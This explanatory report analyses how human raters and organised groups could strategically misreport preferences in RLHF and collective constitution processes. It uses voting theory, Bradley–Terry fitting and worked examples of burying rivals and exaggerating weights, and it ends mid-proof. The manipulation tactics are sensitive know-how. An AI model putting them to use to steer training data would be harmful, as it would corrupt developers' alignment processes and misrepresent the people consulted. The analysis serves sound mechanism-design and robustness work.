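# Strategic misreporting in multi-stage aggregation of human preferences for AI training

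## How human preferences are collected and combined to train AI

Companies that develop AI systems such as chatbots ask people which of a model's answers they prefer, and use the replies to change how the model behaves. These participants include raters, who compare or score a model's outputs, usually for pay, and members of the public whom a developer has asked what a model should and should not do. Participants disagree, so the developer has to combine their reports, often in several stages. Each stage turns many people's reports into a result that the next stage uses. A participant who understands the process may see that reporting something other than their real preference would lead to a final result they like better. Doing so is called strategic misreporting. Voting theorists have long studied it in elections, but there is little direct evidence of it from AI training.

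### From one comparison to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. First, the developer takes a language model that has learned to continue text and trains it to answer questions and follow instructions. Second, the developer collects raters' comparisons of responses and uses them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. Third, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

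For each comparison, the rater reads a prompt and two responses and marks which response is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Developers commonly reduce either kind of rating to "A" or "B" before they fit the reward model. Chatbots also collect preferences from ordinary users, by showing two answers side by side or by providing thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

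Developers keep buying new comparisons as the model changes, because comparisons are most useful when the responses come from its current version. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as six weeks of weekly batches, and Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 phases. A rater who stays on through such a contract answers in several rounds, with the developer asking the same people each time. By the later rounds, the rater may be judging a model that their earlier answers have already changed.

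To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the chance that a judge prefers one item to another. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 75 choose A. The fitting procedure finds the scores, a for A and b for B, that make the observed choices most probable. With only this pair to fit, the formula must return 0.75, so exp(a − b) must equal 3 and the gap a − b must be about 1.10. Only the gap matters, so scores of 1.10 and 0 fit as well as 5.10 and 4. A real reward model is a language model with a small scoring component on top. It fits comparisons on many prompts at once, which lets it score responses no rater has seen.

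In the last step, training pushes the language model, called a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible response, toward high scores and penalises it for drifting from where it began. In the ideal solution given by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(β × score), where β sets how hard the training pushes. If A and B began equally likely and A has a score 1.10 higher than B's, A becomes three times as likely as B when β is 1, and 27 times as likely when β is 3. A small shift in the fitted scores, whatever caused it, can therefore become a large shift in behaviour.

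RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train on tasks where a program can check the answer, and they use AI models to produce some of the comparisons. Lambert describes the proportion of AI-produced comparisons as unknown for the latest models. Human judgement matters most for tasks without a checkable answer, where people are also most likely to disagree.

### Why fitting a reward model is also a decision

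If 75 of 100 raters choose A and 25 choose B, it might be that all 100 would agree on reflection that A is better, and 25 chose B by mistake. Or 75 might want blunt advice and 25 gentle advice, and nobody made a mistake. The fitted gap is 1.10 in both cases.

In the first case the developer has measured something, but in the second the developer has decided, perhaps without noticing, how much the wishes of 25 people count against those of 75. Halpern and colleagues argue that when raters really disagree, reward modelling is not only statistical estimation but also a way of aggregating preferences. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, make the same point about machine learning more widely, where systems combine people's preferences "often implicitly and without explicit normative scrutiny". Under ideal conditions, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses in the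 same order as the Borda count, a familiar voting rule defined below. Many developers take a majority vote among raters on each pair before fitting, which adds a stage of aggregation and amounts to a different rule.

A rater who wants gentle advice, for example, and expects to be outnumbered might misreport their preferences, while one who thinks there is a single right answer and wants the developer to find it has little reason to do so.

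### Four reasons an answer can differ from a preference

A sincere report states the participant's real preference, while a strategic misreport departs from it to get a better final result. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, a survey chapter, uses the technical term "manipulation" for this kind of misreporting, and the term need not imply blame.

Raters also give wrong answers for reasons unrelated to strategy. One is noise, as when an attentive rater with a clear preference misreads a sentence or picks the wrong response from a close pair. Another is low effort, as when a rater rushes to earn more per hour and does not care what the result is. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, excluded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete response pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

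The remaining possibility is that the participant has no settled preference to report. Ten people in the same study judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, also found instability in two larger sets of ratings. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on a 100-point scale. The researchers examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored the same response at least 15 points apart, and attributed 57% to the absence of any real opinion and 32% to opinions formed on the spot. Inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention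 checks, so carelessness does not explain all of it.

This report covers only strategy, but anyone looking for it in real data has to separate it from the other three, and the obvious tests do not do this well. Asking the same question twice catches unstable preferences, but a strategic participant can give the same false answer both times. A lean in one direction does not prove strategy either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent raters in one dataset scored content about 13 points less harmful on average, with no sign that anyone was trying to steer the outcome. Cleaning the data can also change the results. Removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

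Paid raters work to written instructions, and it is also unclear what a sincere report would be when those instructions conflict with their own values. Lambert lists as an open question which of the two raters follow. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, suggests that raters may answer strategically if they believe certain patterns of answers lead to better outcomes for them. This is a reasonable concern about incentives, but it is not a finding about how raters behave.

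### Five voting rules on one set of ballots

Most of the work on misreporting comes from voting theory, and a few of its rules are also used in AI training. Suppose 19 participants rank four options as follows (the ballots come from *Voting Methods*, a reference article on how groups choose).

| Number of participants | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | B | C | D |
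| 5 | B | C | D | A |
| 4 | D | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |

If everybody answers sincerely, the rules give these results:

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Each person names one option; the most votes win | A wins with 7 |
| Two-round runoff | Each person names one option; the two leaders meet in a second vote, unless one already has a majority | A and B go through; A wins 10–9 |
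| Instant runoff | Each person submits one ranking; the count removes the option with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to their next surviving choice, and repeats | C goes out, then B; D beats A 12–7 |
| Approval voting | Each person names as many options as they like; the most approvals win | B wins with 16 if everyone approves their top two; C wins with 19 if everyone approves their top three |
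| Borda count | Each person submits one ranking; with four options, places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points | B wins with 37, ahead of C on 30, A on 24 and D on 23 |

Every option wins under some rule, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Approval voting alone can produce either of two winners, depending on where sincere voters draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable options. In a two-round runoff, people vote again after seeing the first result, whereas an instant runoff works out all its eliminations from a single ballot, a difference that will matter for misreporting.

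Under the two-round runoff, sincere voting elects A. One of the five people who rank B first can change this result alone by naming D instead. The first vote then becomes A 7, D 5, B 4, C 3, so A and D go through, and D wins the second vote 12–7. This strategic misreport benefits the person, who ranks D third and A last.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is strategyproof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The example shows that the two-round runoff is not strategyproof. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s that most alternatives are not strategyproof either.

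Their theorem concerns rules that accept any ranking of the options from each voter and return exactly one winner, with chance playing no part. Suppose such a rule meets two conditions:

- At least three different options can win, each under some set of ballots.
- No voter is a dictator, meaning someone whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, whatever everyone else reports.

A deterministic voting rule that picks one winner from any rankings voters submit cannot be strategyproof if it has at least three possible winners and no dictator. For at least one combination of true preferences, when everyone else reports sincerely, some voter can get a winner they prefer by submitting a false ranking instead of a sincere one.

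Replacing rankings with approvals or numerical scores does not avoid the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, derived the result from a broader theorem about any procedure in which people's actions jointly determine an outcome without chance. Outside trivial cases, no such procedure can guarantee everyone an action that is best for them whatever the others do.

The exception for two outcomes does not cover RLHF, even though a rater compares only two responses at a time. If a majority vote on the pair had no effect beyond choosing between them, a rater could do no better than answer sincerely. But the comparison also helps train a reward model that scores an unlimited range of other responses. The final outcome is a trained policy, and there are far more than two possible policies. Relaxing the condition that voters may hold any ranking is more promising, because strategyproof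 rules exist for some restricted patterns of preference.

The theorem guarantees that a participant can gain by misreporting under at least one combination of preferences. It does not establish how common such combinations are or how large the gain is. An and Du describe a measure of the gain, called regret, that researchers use when they train auction rules by machine learning. Regret is the most that one participant could gain by misreporting while everyone else's reports stay fixed. A strategyproof rule has zero regret for every participant in every situation. A rule that is not strategyproof might still have almost no regret in the situations that occur in practice.

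It also leaves open whether people notice when a misreport would help them. The B supporter in the example had to know, or guess, that B led D by a single vote and would lose to A in the second round. Had B led D by three votes, one switch would have changed nothing. Computer scientists once hoped that the difficulty of working out a good misreport would protect some rules from manipulation. Shah's lecture slides list the single transferable vote (which with one winner is the instant runoff) among the rules for which finding a successful misreport is NP-hard, roughly meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Plurality and the Borda count are not on that list. This protection is limited because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and for many rules fast algorithms succeed on almost all sets of ballots. Estimating how often people without an algorithm spot the opportunity and take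 it requires evidence from elections and experiments.

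## Where a multi-stage process gives people a reason to misreport

Opportunities to gain by misreporting depend on the details of a process, so its designer, or anyone judging it, should first list its stages. For each stage, the list should state who reports and what the organisers compute from the reports, which is enough to identify the voting rule, even where nobody has called it one. It should also state what participants see afterwards, which determines whether they can learn from one stage and adjust in the next. Finally, it should state what the next stage does with the result, which determines how much a single false answer can affect.

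### Collective Constitutional AI

In AI training, a constitution is a written list of principles that a developer trains a model to follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, normally writes its own. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, built one from public input instead. They recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, excluding people unfamiliar with generative AI. They told participants that the result would be rules for training a chatbot.

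| Stage | Who reports | What the organisers compute | What participants see next | Use in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing statements | Participants who have already voted on 30 statements, or on all available | Moderators cut 1,127 submissions to 275 | Statements by other people | The surviving statements stay open to votes |
| Voting | All participants, by choosing "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" (38,252 votes) | Software sorts participants into opinion groups and scores each statement | More statements to vote on | The scores decide which statements survive |
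| Selection | Nobody | Researchers keep the top-scoring statements up to 95 distinct ideas, then merge and reword them | No further questions | The reworded statements become the constitution used in training |

The score has the name group-aware consensus. The software first puts people who vote alike into the same group, and here it found two groups. For each statement it then estimates the chance that a random member of each group agrees, and multiplies the two:

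score = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.765 and passes the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 98% and 60% support scores 0.588 and fails, however large the group with 98% support is. The rule protects the smaller group from being outvoted, and for the same reason it gives each member of that group more influence than a member of the larger one.

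The main text of Huang and colleagues' paper does not discuss strategic voting, and the safeguards it describes deal with confusion and clutter. For example, they required 30 votes before a first submission because this reduced duplicate and nonsensical statements. Three researchers also independently merged similar statements, which would hinder strategic participants because an idea gained no extra weight when many people submitted it.

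### OpenAI's collection of views on its Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For every prompt they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, scored ready-made criteria and wrote their own. They did not see the Spec itself. In earlier pilot studies, also with about 1,000 people, OpenAI had asked about proposed rules as well as behaviour, which makes it easier for a participant to try to influence a particular rule.

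OpenAI first had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same responses as the participants, according to the Spec. Participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI then used two methods to find changes to the Spec where the rankings diverged. In the first, an AI model drafted changes and kept those that brought the Ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher drafted changes and an AI model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. No voting rule turned the rankings directly into changes, so the nearest thing to an aggregation rule is the measure of agreement used in the first method. Staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and other risks, and adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants.

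OpenAI's account lists many limitations, including the small sample and the Ranker's imperfect reading of the Spec, but does not mention participants who misreport. The manipulation it does mention is what users might do with a model under a permissive rule.

In *CoVal*, a newer OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected explicit criteria from the crowd for contested prompts, as well as rankings, so that others can inspect why people preferred one response. Scores derived from these criteria predicted human rankings outside the data used to build them. This is useful for the developer, but it also means that a false criterion could affect the scores of responses that the person who wrote it never saw. However, written criteria give auditors stated reasons to check, which a bare ranking lacks.

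### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that drafts statements for small groups who disagree about a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They named it the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas. Their experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, usually in groups of five. The purpose was to find common ground, not to set a chatbot's values, but the procedure is a good test case because it asks the same people for input five times:

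1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements, and a reward model predicts from each opinion how its writer would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats this to produce several statements.
2. Participants rank these statements. The system combines the real rankings and shows the group the winner.
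3. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements, again with predicted rankings.
4. Participants rank the revised statements, and the system picks a winner.
5. Participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Both the predicted and the real rankings go through the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares every pair of statements. A statement that beats each of the others head to head wins. If there is a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the strongest chains of victories determine the winner. Near-identical statements do not split the vote. With three or more statements, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that the method is not strategyproof, meaning a person can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

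The predicted rankings deserve attention in any evaluation of such a design, because someone who misreports their opinion in step 1 changes a predicted ballot in an election they never see, before they have ranked anything.

The organisers are more open about manipulation here than in the other cases. Tessler and colleagues note that in ordinary group discussion some people may strategically adopt extreme views to gain influence, and that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) add that the system assumes sincere input, and that people might learn to manipulate the result through repeated use, even without understanding precisely how the system works. They call for research and for red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). One reason they give for using rankings is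 that a rule that adds up the strength of people's preferences may be easier to exploit by dramatically overstating how much one likes or dislikes an option.

### RLHF repeated over successive models

Repeated RLHF has fewer kinds of stage, but the developer repeats the cycle of comparing, fitting and training for each new batch. The developer aggregates the raters' answers with a Bradley–Terry fit, often after a majority vote on each pair. A rater who sees only pairs of responses can learn about other people's answers only from how the model's behaviour shifts between batches, if at all.

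The Habermas Machine is a small, documented example of a multi-stage process. Tessler and colleagues improved it over successive rounds of data collection, with training data from 2,473 participants in 578 groups. They turned participants' rankings into pairwise comparisons and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to them. Unlike an ordinary reward model, theirs makes a separate prediction for each person, and a known voting rule then combines the predictions. An ordinary reward model gives one score for everybody, so the combining happens inside the fitting procedure, where neither raters nor outside reviewers can easily see it.

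An and Du list robustness to strategic manipulation among 18 open problems for learned aggregation systems, so someone designing an RLHF process cannot rely on an established guarantee and has to work out the incentives case by case.

### Four conditions for strategic misreporting

A false answer is worth giving only if the likely benefit outweighs the risk and the effort. Compare it with the sincere answer. Let p be the chance that the false answer changes the final result in the participant's favour, and g how much they would gain. Let q be the chance that it changes the result against them, and l how much they would lose. If c is the cost of working out what to report, misreporting pays when

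p × g > q × l + c

Four features of a participant's situation determine whether this holds.

The sizes of g and l depend on the person's stake in the result. Someone who does not care how the model behaves has nothing to gain from misreporting under any rule.

A real chance of changing the result sets p and q. Both are tiny when one answer is lost among thousands.

Knowing the rule and other people's views widens the gap between p and q and lowers c. With poor information, the participant who named D in the earlier runoff example could have made their own favourite lose.

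Being able to coordinate raises p, because people who switch together can change a result that none of them could change alone. It also means less work for each person, since one member can work out the best answer and tell the rest. A single well-informed person in a small group can do without coordination, but in a process with a thousand participants it may be the only way to make p large enough to matter.

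### A paid rater, a random citizen and an organised group

Most paid raters probably have little stake in which final model results. The US raters who compared the finished models for Huang and colleagues earned at least $15.50 an hour, and an hourly wage gives no reason to prefer one model to another. Some raters will have political or moral reasons to prefer one. A designer can also create a stake by accident. In one Habermas Machine experiment, human mediators wrote competing statements and could earn bonuses of up to roughly half their base pay when the group preferred theirs. The bonus was meant to encourage good writing, but the same bonus for people who rank statements would reward them for steering the vote.

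A rater can have considerable influence on the outcome, because one person may supply many comparisons over several weeks. Raters usually know little about each other's choices because they work alone. Coordination would be difficult for strangers on a platform and much easier for colleagues at the same data vendor, or for a vendor that issues its own instructions.

A randomly chosen citizen has about the same stake as any other user, has little influence in a sample of 1,000, and is unlikely to know the other participants. These conditions change when citizens meet. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents deliberated over three weekends about their local government's use of AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. They were deciding about public services, not model training, but each resident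 had one voice in 40, lived under the resulting policy, and had time to learn what the others thought and to form alliances. Their strong consensus might be entirely sincere, but the number of approved proposals is not enough to tell.

An organised group is the most likely to meet all four conditions. Its stake can be large because, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and security, a constitution or Model Spec may guide the production of synthetic training data, enter the model's reasoning, or serve as a scorecard afterwards. A group can also study the rule and tell its members how to answer. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that groups with more time, coordination or knowledge of the process can dominate traditional consultations. However, if a hundred members turn out and all state their real views, they make the sample unrepresentative without misreporting,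 so a strategyproof rule would not help.

How the organisers recruit participants may therefore matter more than how they count responses. If an organisation's members make up 1% of the population, random selection gives them about 10 of 1,002 places, while an open invitation lets the organisation send all of them.

Extra stages can make this worse. The same essay proposes splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables in clusters of ten. If every level were decided by majority vote, 216 people could determine the final result, provided six of them sat at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine does not use simple majority voting, and random seating would make that arrangement very unlikely, but letting people choose their tables would remove the protection of random seating.

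The developer's final say, by contrast, weakens the incentive to misreport. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in a commentary that AI constitutions do not come from a democratic process that signals broad consent. When a company can discard any proposal, p falls for every participant, sincere or not, which makes manipulation less worthwhile but also discourages participation.

### The most exposed stage in each process

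In Collective Constitutional AI, the voting stage gives people a reason to misreport. If all 38,252 votes were cast on the 275 surviving statements, each statement received about 139 on average. With two groups of equal size, about 70 people in each group judged a typical statement. If one of them switched from "Agree" to "Disagree", the group's support would fall by about 1.4 percentage points. With 90% support in the other group, the statement's score would fall by about 0.013, which matters only if the statement is already close to the cut-off.

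Ten people in the same group could lower the score by about 0.13, enough to remove a statement that would otherwise have scored 0.84. But participants voted on an average of only about 38 of the 275 statements. If the software showed statements evenly, a conspiracy would need around 70 members in the sample to get ten votes on a chosen statement. Random recruitment makes that very hard, but it would be fairly easy to organise in an open online consultation with the same rule. A smaller opinion group would take fewer people to influence, and since the votes determine the groups, members might even try to vote in a way that places them in the smaller one.

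In OpenAI's exercise, the weak point is the step that turns disagreements into proposals. One version of the automated method examined a single conversation at a time, so a proposal could begin with the few people who had ranked responses to that prompt. If a coordinated group gave matching rankings and explanations, they would look much like a shared preference. The later test against the wider set of rankings and the staff review both limit the damage. Participants also had little idea how their answers would affect the Spec, which they did not see. OpenAI has since reorganised the Spec around five values, in October 2026, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

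The critique is probably the stage of the Habermas Machine most exposed to misreporting. Tessler and colleagues measured how closely each group statement followed the minority's and the majority's opinions. The first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.29, which matched the minority's average share of the group. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36. The organisers reasonably present this as evidence that the system takes account of dissent, and participants preferred the revised statements in about two-thirds of comparisons. But someone who knew that objecting had this effect could exaggerate or invent an objection. The measurements do not show whether anyone did. Each participant in a group of five also has a far better chance of changing the text than one in a sample of 1,000. However, participants had no stake in the result, because the statements did not bind anyone.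 *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* leaves open whether people would still take part in good faith if real political decisions followed.

In repeated RLHF, raters can misreport only through their comparisons, and the process's exposure to misreporting depends heavily on how many people judge each pair. If three raters vote and the majority decides, one rater determines the outcome whenever the other two disagree. When 75% of raters prefer response A, two randomly chosen raters disagree 37.5% of the time. Changing the trained model in a chosen direction would still take many such decisions.

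Participants in a one-off exercise don't know how their reports will affect the developer's decisions, but they can learn this if the exercise is repeated. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) called its work with Anthropic a pilot, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback mechanisms such as collective alignment. Each further run would give returning participants, and organisations that follow the published results, another chance to connect what people reported with what the developer changed.

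## What one rater can gain when answers are combined once

In the simplest process, every rater answers once, and the developer fits one reward model and uses it to train the AI. Raters see no interim results and cannot answer again, so any gain from misreporting comes from the aggregation rule itself. Research on this case uses proofs and constructed examples about RLHF to show what a rater could gain, but it includes no observations of real raters trying to do so.

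### Why a reward model ranks responses by Borda score

For any two responses y and z in a fixed set of candidates for one prompt, let P(y over z) be the share of raters who prefer y. The Borda score of y is its average win rate, or the average of P(y over z) across the candidates z. Apart from scale, this is the same as giving points by rank, because a response earns one point from a rater for every candidate it beats.

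At the best-fitting scores, no small change to any one of them can improve the fit. Halpern and colleagues write this condition out. With r(y) for the score of y, it requires for every response that

average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(r(z) − r(y))) = average over z of P(y over z)

The left side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts for y, and the right side is y's Borda score. If the two differed, raising or lowering r(y) to bring them closer would improve the fit. Against a fixed set of candidates, a response's predicted win rate always rises with its fitted score, so of any two responses, the one with the higher Borda score must also have the higher fitted score.

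Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the result for RLHF and pointed out that raters may be able to gain by misreporting, because participants sometimes can under the Borda count.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, an even mix of pairs (or at least the same odds of appearing on either side of a pair), and a score for each response that can be set freely. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, because a response that everybody prefers would otherwise get an infinite score. Real reward models meet none of these conditions exactly. They learn from a few comparisons per prompt, and changing one response's score also changes the scores of similar text. Borda therefore only approximates what they do. The approximation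 is worse when the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before fitting, which produces the Copeland rule, a ranking by the number of majority contests each response wins.

### Burying a strong rival

Burying means ranking a strong rival lower than one's true preferences would place it. Suppose ten raters judge three responses, and write ABC for "A over B over C". Five raters prefer ABC, four prefer BAC and one prefers CAB. If all of them report sincerely, A beats B by 6 to 4, and A and B each beat C by 9 to 1. The Borda totals are 15 for A, 13 for B and 2 for C.

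If three of the four BAC raters report BCA instead, A's wins over C drop from nine to six and its total falls to 12. B still has 13 and finishes first, although six of the ten raters prefer A to B and reported that preference.

Some developers have raters rank several responses and then split each ranking into pairs. If raters instead compare only two responses at a time, each of the three raters needs to give just one false answer, choosing C over A. That comparison doesn't include B, their favourite, so an auditor who looked only at questions about B would find nothing wrong.

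If only one rater buried A, it would still come first, and if two did, it would tie with B. A trained model does not always give the top response, however. Using the formula for the ideal policy from the first section, with β at 3 and all three responses equally likely before training, the results are:

| BAC raters who bury A | Borda totals (A, B, C) | Fitted score of A minus B | Model gives A | Model gives B |
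|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15, 13, 2 | 0.34 | 74% | 26% |
| 1 | 14, 13, 3 | 0.16 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 13, 13, 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12, 13, 5 | −0.15 | 39% | 60% |

One rater acting alone raises B's share from 26% to 38%, while C stays below 1%. By contrast, one ballot in an election with a single winner usually changes nothing. In a pool of 1,000 raters with the same mix of preferences, the same false answer would move B's share by only about a tenth of a percentage point. A rater who supplied a large part of the comparisons would have more effect.

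Burying can also go wrong. If all four BAC raters bury A and the five ABC raters respond by burying B, the totals become A 11, B 8 and C 11. C ties with A for first place, although nine of the ten raters think C is the worst response.

The opportunity depends on choices the developer makes. If raters compared only A and B, no false answer could help B's supporters. With a majority vote on each pair before the fit, A would still beat both rivals after three raters had buried it, so this particular attempt would fail. (The Copeland rule is not strategyproof either, and other sets of preferences would give someone an opening.)

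What a rater can gain also depends on how hard training pushes toward high scores. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if raters can only pick a side in each pair. This is compatible with the ten-rater example because the proof assumes that the finished model will face the same mix of pairs as the raters did, and will choose between them with the fitted probabilities. Each response's share of the model's choices is then proportional to its Borda total. In the example, A would get 50%, B 43% and C 7%. After three raters bury A, the shares would be 40%, 43% and 17%. Those raters would gain nothing for B, their first choice, and would shift 10 percentage points from A, their second choice, to C, their last.

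Burying therefore benefits a rater when training does more than reproduce the raters' choices, as it does in ordinary RLHF. A developer who optimizes heavily against the reward model should not rely on the strategyproofness result.

### Overstating a dislike

A developer who records which rater gave each answer can estimate each rater's preferences separately and then combine them. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study methods of this kind. They describe each response by a list of features and each rater by a list of weights, and a response's value to a rater is the weighted sum of its features. A strategic rater answers comparisons between responses as someone with different weights would.

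The paper's first example has two raters and two responses. Each response has two features, say brevity and politeness. Rater 1 cares only about brevity and has weights (1, 0), while rater 2 cares only about politeness and has weights (0, 1). Response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has (3/4, 0). The developer uses Pessimistic Social Welfare, which picks the policy with the highest total value while allowing cautiously for errors in the estimates. With enough data, the caution makes no difference.

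| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| True value to rater 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to rater 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 3/4 |
| Value to rater 1 if they report (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total the developer then calculates | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If both raters answer sincerely, the developer chooses a. If rater 1 pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity, the developer chooses b. Rater 1 gains 1/4, rater 2 loses 1/2, and the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

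The same lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect whoever is worst off. If rater 2 instead has weights of (1/2, 1/2), response a is worth 1/2 to both raters, while b is worth 3/4 to rater 1 and 3/8 to rater 2. The method picks a if both raters report sincerely. But if rater 1 reports (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to rater 1, so the method switches to b to protect that rater. The true total rises from 1 to 9/8, but the value to the worst-off rater falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

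### Can one rater ruin the outcome?

According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, a single strategic rater can cause "arbitrarily large misalignment with social welfare". Their proof uses a response that scores highly on a feature nobody cares about.

For example, suppose eleven raters can each have a weight vector of length up to 10. Ten put a weight of 1 on accuracy, and the eleventh puts a weight of 1 on humour. Response a scores almost 1 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. Response b scores 0 for accuracy, 0.01 for humour and almost 1 for British spelling, which none of the raters care about. If everyone reports sincerely, a wins with a total value of about 10. The eleventh rater then claims to care only about British spelling, with the full weight of 10. If b's spelling score is slightly higher than a's accuracy score, this report narrowly outweighs the other ten, and b wins. The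 eleventh rater gains 0.01, while the true total value falls from about 10 to 0.01.

The example depends on each of the other ten raters reporting only a tenth of the strength the method allows, while the manipulator reports all of it. If the ten also cared at full strength, they would outweigh the lie by ten to one. In the general proof, the other raters' combined weight always equals the maximum for one person, so with 1,001 raters and the same limit, each of the other thousand would have a weight of only 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as an average over raters, but this proof uses the sum. Measured as an average, the loss shrinks as the pool grows, because there is less value per person to lose, even though the manipulator destroys nearly all of it.

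An obvious defence is to rescale everyone's estimated weights to the same length. The ten sincere raters together then count ten times as much as the manipulator, and the attack fails. It would fail in any pool of three or more raters with these preferences. Rescaling reduces the damage one rater can do, but it does not make the method strategyproof, because the incentive to misreport remains. In the two-rater example, the false report (1, −1) shrinks to about (0.71, −0.71). The developer then calculates 0.50 for a and 0.53 for b, and still chooses b.

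Raters who only choose between two responses can still exaggerate, because the Bradley–Terry model estimates how strong a preference is from how consistently a rater chooses. If somebody picks the shorter of two similar responses 75% of the time, the fitted gap between the responses is 1.10. If they deliberately pick it 95% of the time, the gap is 2.94, and they appear to care nearly three times as much. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when choice probabilities reveal strength in this way, a rater in their model always gains by exaggerating further, so there is no best report.

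It is less clear whether this counts as lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues define a sincere rater as one who chooses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities for their true weights, and so sometimes picks the response they like less. They adopt this definition to separate strategy from the correction of noise. But it implies that a careful rater who always picks the response they prefer is misreporting. The definition of sincerity used here treats that rater as truthful, and a developer would probably be glad to have them.

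Pooling the answers also limits exaggeration. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, each rater's influence is proportional to their share of the comparisons. Someone who supplies one answer in a thousand cannot gain more influence than that share by answering consistently. The example of ruin depends on a method that estimates each person's weights separately and lets large ones count for more.

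Such methods exist because giving everyone equal influence can let a majority's mild preferences override a minority's strong ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and mildly prefer other content, while a minority badly need the information. A method that counts each choice equally will leave the information out. A method that measures how much people care could keep it, but would also reward anyone who exaggerates their need.

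### What it costs to rule out misreporting

If misreporting can do harm, a developer might look for a method that is strategyproof under all circumstances. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a discouraging result about this. With k raters, any strategyproof method must in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. The argument for methods that do not use chance runs as follows:

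1. Take any election with k voters and several options, and turn it into an RLHF problem with one prompt. Each option becomes a response with a feature of its own, so that raters' weights can express any ranking.
2. Let each rater value their first choice at 1, their second at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0.
3. Whatever response the RLHF method picks, call it the winner of the election. If the method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule.
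4. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the rule must then have a dictator or fewer than three possible winners.
5. If it has a dictator, suppose that the dictator ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The rule picks A, with a total value of 1. B would have given almost k.
6. If only two responses can ever win, suppose that everyone gives those two almost no value. The rule picks one of them anyway.

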